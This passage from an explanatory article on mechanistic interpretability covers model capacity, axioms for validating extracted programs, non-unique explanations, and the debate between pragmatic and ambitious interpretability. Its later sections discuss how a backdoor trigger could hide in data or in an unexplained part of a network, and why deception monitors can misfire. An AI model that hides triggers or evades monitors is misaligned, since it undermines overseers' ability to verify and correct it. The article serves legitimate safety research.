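$$7 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \div 8 \approx 3.15 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 3 gigabytes. A program of that size is not short by any standard.

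However, the figure is a rough ceiling, not a measurement of what a 7-billion-parameter model contains. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues found that a model begins to generalize, and memorizes less about individual examples, once the training data exceed its capacity. Ordinary text has patterns that compress well, so a model trained on it need not fill its capacity with random detail.

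Estimates of capacity also vary with the method. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li earlier estimated 2 bits per parameter using made-up facts, which would give 1.75 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits for small transformers that memorized random labels, which would give 0.7 gigabytes. Even the lowest of these figures is far more code than anyone could read.

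The usual reply is that the facts can go in a table beside the code. Engineers can verify a program without reading the table it uses. For example, they can prove that for every sorted table and every name, a search procedure returns the entry for that name if there is one, and reports its absence otherwise. The proof is the same length for ten entries as for ten billion. By this argument, only the code needs to be short, and a few gigabytes of data would not prevent verification.

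This works for knowledge that fits in a table, such as birthdays and chemical formulas, if someone can extract it from the network. But much of what a language model learns has no obvious key to look it up by, such as which of two correct sentences sounds more natural, or how strongly a sarcastic opening should change the meaning of what follows. The same is true of the arithmetic neurons, whose small weighted preferences combine to produce the answer. Moving the weights to a table would shorten the code without making the behaviour easier to understand.

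The other difficulty is that safety may depend on the contents of the table. The search theorem guarantees that the program returns what the table contains, but not that the entry is true or harmless. A backdoor can be a single entry that makes the program behave differently when its input contains a certain phrase. A random eight-byte trigger could sit among 3 gigabytes of legitimate data, and nobody would find it by reading the code. Engineers would have to check every entry or prove that the program is safe whatever the table contains. Such a proof is realistic for limits such as "never write outside this folder", which code can enforce for any data. It is much harder for "never give dangerous advice", because the advice may come from the table.

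### Axioms for matching the steps

Suppose a short program does match a network's outputs. To show that it also describes how the network works, researchers need a definition of matching steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, offer one. They divide the network N and the program P into the same number of steps. For each step $i$, one function, $\alpha_i$, translates the network's internal numbers into the program's values, and another, $\gamma_i$, translates back. Four axioms then require N and P to agree on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

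| Axiom | What runs | What must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | N and P each run the first $i$ steps | The values after step $i$ |
| Component equivalence | P runs only step $i$, starting from N's values | The values after step $i$ |
| Prefix replaceability | P runs the first $i$ steps and N finishes | The final answer |
| Component replaceability | P runs only step $i$ and N does the rest | The final answer |

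For example, if $N_{\le i}$ and $P_{\le i}$ are the first $i$ steps of each, prefix equivalence requires

$$\Pr_x\bigl[\alpha_i(N_{\le i}(x)) = P_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\bigr] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Checking steps one at a time is not enough because small errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, each step is 95% accurate alone, but the program could make an error at some step on every input. The prefix axioms test for this directly. Researchers estimate $\varepsilon$ from a sample, so passing the axioms is statistical evidence, not proof.

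Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a formula such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)", and the network must determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. The network was right on 99.76% of the test set.

The first layer of the 2-SAT network reads the formula and groups the two parts of each clause. The second layer checks assignments. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, and 34 neurons divide them up, each responding to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network classifies the formula as satisfiable. The network learned to use brute force at this scale, although much faster methods exist for large 2-SAT problems.

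The researchers wrote two versions of the program. The simpler one describes each neuron with a list of assignments, and the neuron is on if any of them satisfies the formula. In the real network, satisfying an assignment sometimes makes a neuron less active, so the other version uses a decision tree for each neuron. The table gives upper confidence limits for the error rates:

| Disagreement with the network | Lists | Decision trees |
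|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The lists predict the answer better than the decision trees do, but they describe the neurons less well. Someone who tested only the outputs would therefore choose the lists, even though the trees describe the steps better.

The results also depend on how the researchers translate between the program and the network. When Palumbo and colleagues put the program's values back into the network, they set each active neuron to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting as active. Without this amplification, the decision trees changed the network's answer on up to 24.9% of formulas, and the lists on up to 13.5%.

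In their second example, a network that adds numbers modulo 113, whether an explanation passes depends heavily on which values count as equal. An earlier explanation of this network passed every axiom with no observed errors when Palumbo and colleagues treated two intermediate states as equal if they led to the same later results. When they instead required the numbers from one step to match to one decimal place, the explanation failed on essentially every input. The first standard ignores differences that have no effect, but it also makes the test of the steps more like a test of the outputs.

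### More than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own tests pick out a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and found that more than one passed in every case. Different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass swap tests like those Lu and colleagues used, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

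The parity network with $c = 2$ is a simple example of how this happens. At each digit it computes $\mathrm{relu}(h + x) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(h + x - 1)$. One reading is that the first relu adds the two bits, and the second takes away 2 if the total is 2. Another is that the first relu computes "$h$ or $x$", the second computes "$h$ and $x$", and the answer is "or, but not both". Both readings give the right answer for all four combinations of bits.

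A harder test separates the "or" reading from the addition reading. If both bits are 1, the first relu outputs 2, but "or" is only 1. If we replace the 2 with 1 at the second digit of the string 111, the state becomes $1 - 2 = -1$ instead of 0. The third digit then gives $\mathrm{relu}(0) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(-1) = 0$, although the right answer is 1. The addition reading passes this test. More demanding tests can therefore eliminate some explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that the usual tests still leave several explanations.

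Because it is hard to find one true explanation, Sun and Toneva address the easier question of whether two networks share an interpretation, which doesn't require identifying it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour, then measure how easily a linear transformation turns one network's internal vectors into another's. If a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network by this measure, they treat the two as sharing an interpretation. The score runs from 0, when the networks are always distinguishable, to 1, when they are indistinguishable.

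The method worked on Sun and Toneva's hand-written list-checking algorithms. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. They then compared GPT-2 models with the Pythia family on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which agrees with what other researchers had found by studying the circuits.

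If this holds more widely, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. For this task, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters counts as equivalent to the one with 160 million under the method. But the method requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant, and someone still has to interpret the small model. Two of the smaller Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

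### When safety depends on the steps

The program's steps do not have to match the network's for the outputs to be safe if a verified program replaces the network, or if someone has proved that the two are equal on the whole domain where people will use the network. Several explanations can then be equally good, and engineers can choose the one that makes the proof easiest.

When the evidence covers only part of that domain, knowing the steps of the network's algorithm helps to predict what it will do on the rest. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites studies in which language models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when the problems used unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. A model that followed the schoolbook method would give the same answer to both.

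They also matter when people want to change or monitor the network. Suppose engineers install an alarm that reads the 34 neurons in the 2-SAT network. The list-based program predicts the final answer very well, but it is wrong about at least one neuron on up to 30.9% of formulas, so an alarm based on it could often misfire. Any monitor meant to detect deception from a language model's internal activity raises the same concern. It needs to read something the model uses, and Lu and colleagues showed that information can be present in a network in a form that plays little part in its answer.

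### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

Researchers disagree about whether to seek a complete account of a large network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the two positions as separate research programmes, pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. Neel Nanda argues for pragmatic interpretability, saying that researchers should work on real models and judge their methods by whether they help with measurable tasks, even if they understand the model only in part. Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends ambitious interpretability. Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and regards this as a long-term bet that deeper understanding will still hold when models change.

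The evidence on arithmetic gives the pragmatists some support. Naganna and colleagues could correct most of a model's addition errors without a full account of how it adds. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar response to their own results, which is to require only that an explanation let people predict or control the network. Several explanations may do this equally well, and under that standard it doesn't matter which one is true.

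ARC's researchers think the ambitious side of interpretability has put too much effort into "partially understanding incredibly complex models" and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. They argue that explaining networks with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can explain a language model with billions. A 7-billion-parameter model is about 16 million times the size of the network they failed to explain. They released AlgZoo partly so that others could make progress on the problem or appreciate how hard it is.

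The two sides differ most over dangers that a partial account can miss. Researchers can find a suspected fault by understanding only the parts of the network that cause it, but to rule out an unknown backdoor they have to account for everything the network might do, because the trigger could be in the part they left unexplained. Pragmatists can reply that no method offers that assurance for a large model today, and that waiting for one would leave models without safeguards that already help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial understanding and the diversion of resources from other safety work among the field's risks.

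Replacing a whole language model with an extracted program would require something close to the ambitious goal, since partial understanding does not produce a complete program. A more modest goal is to prove exact claims about particular mechanisms on bounded sets of inputs, as Somani did for quotation marks, and leave the rest of the network unexplained. Such a proof could show that a given part of a model never does a particular thing on those inputs, even if the explanation is not unique. People would still have to run the network, and they would need other safeguards for all other inputs.
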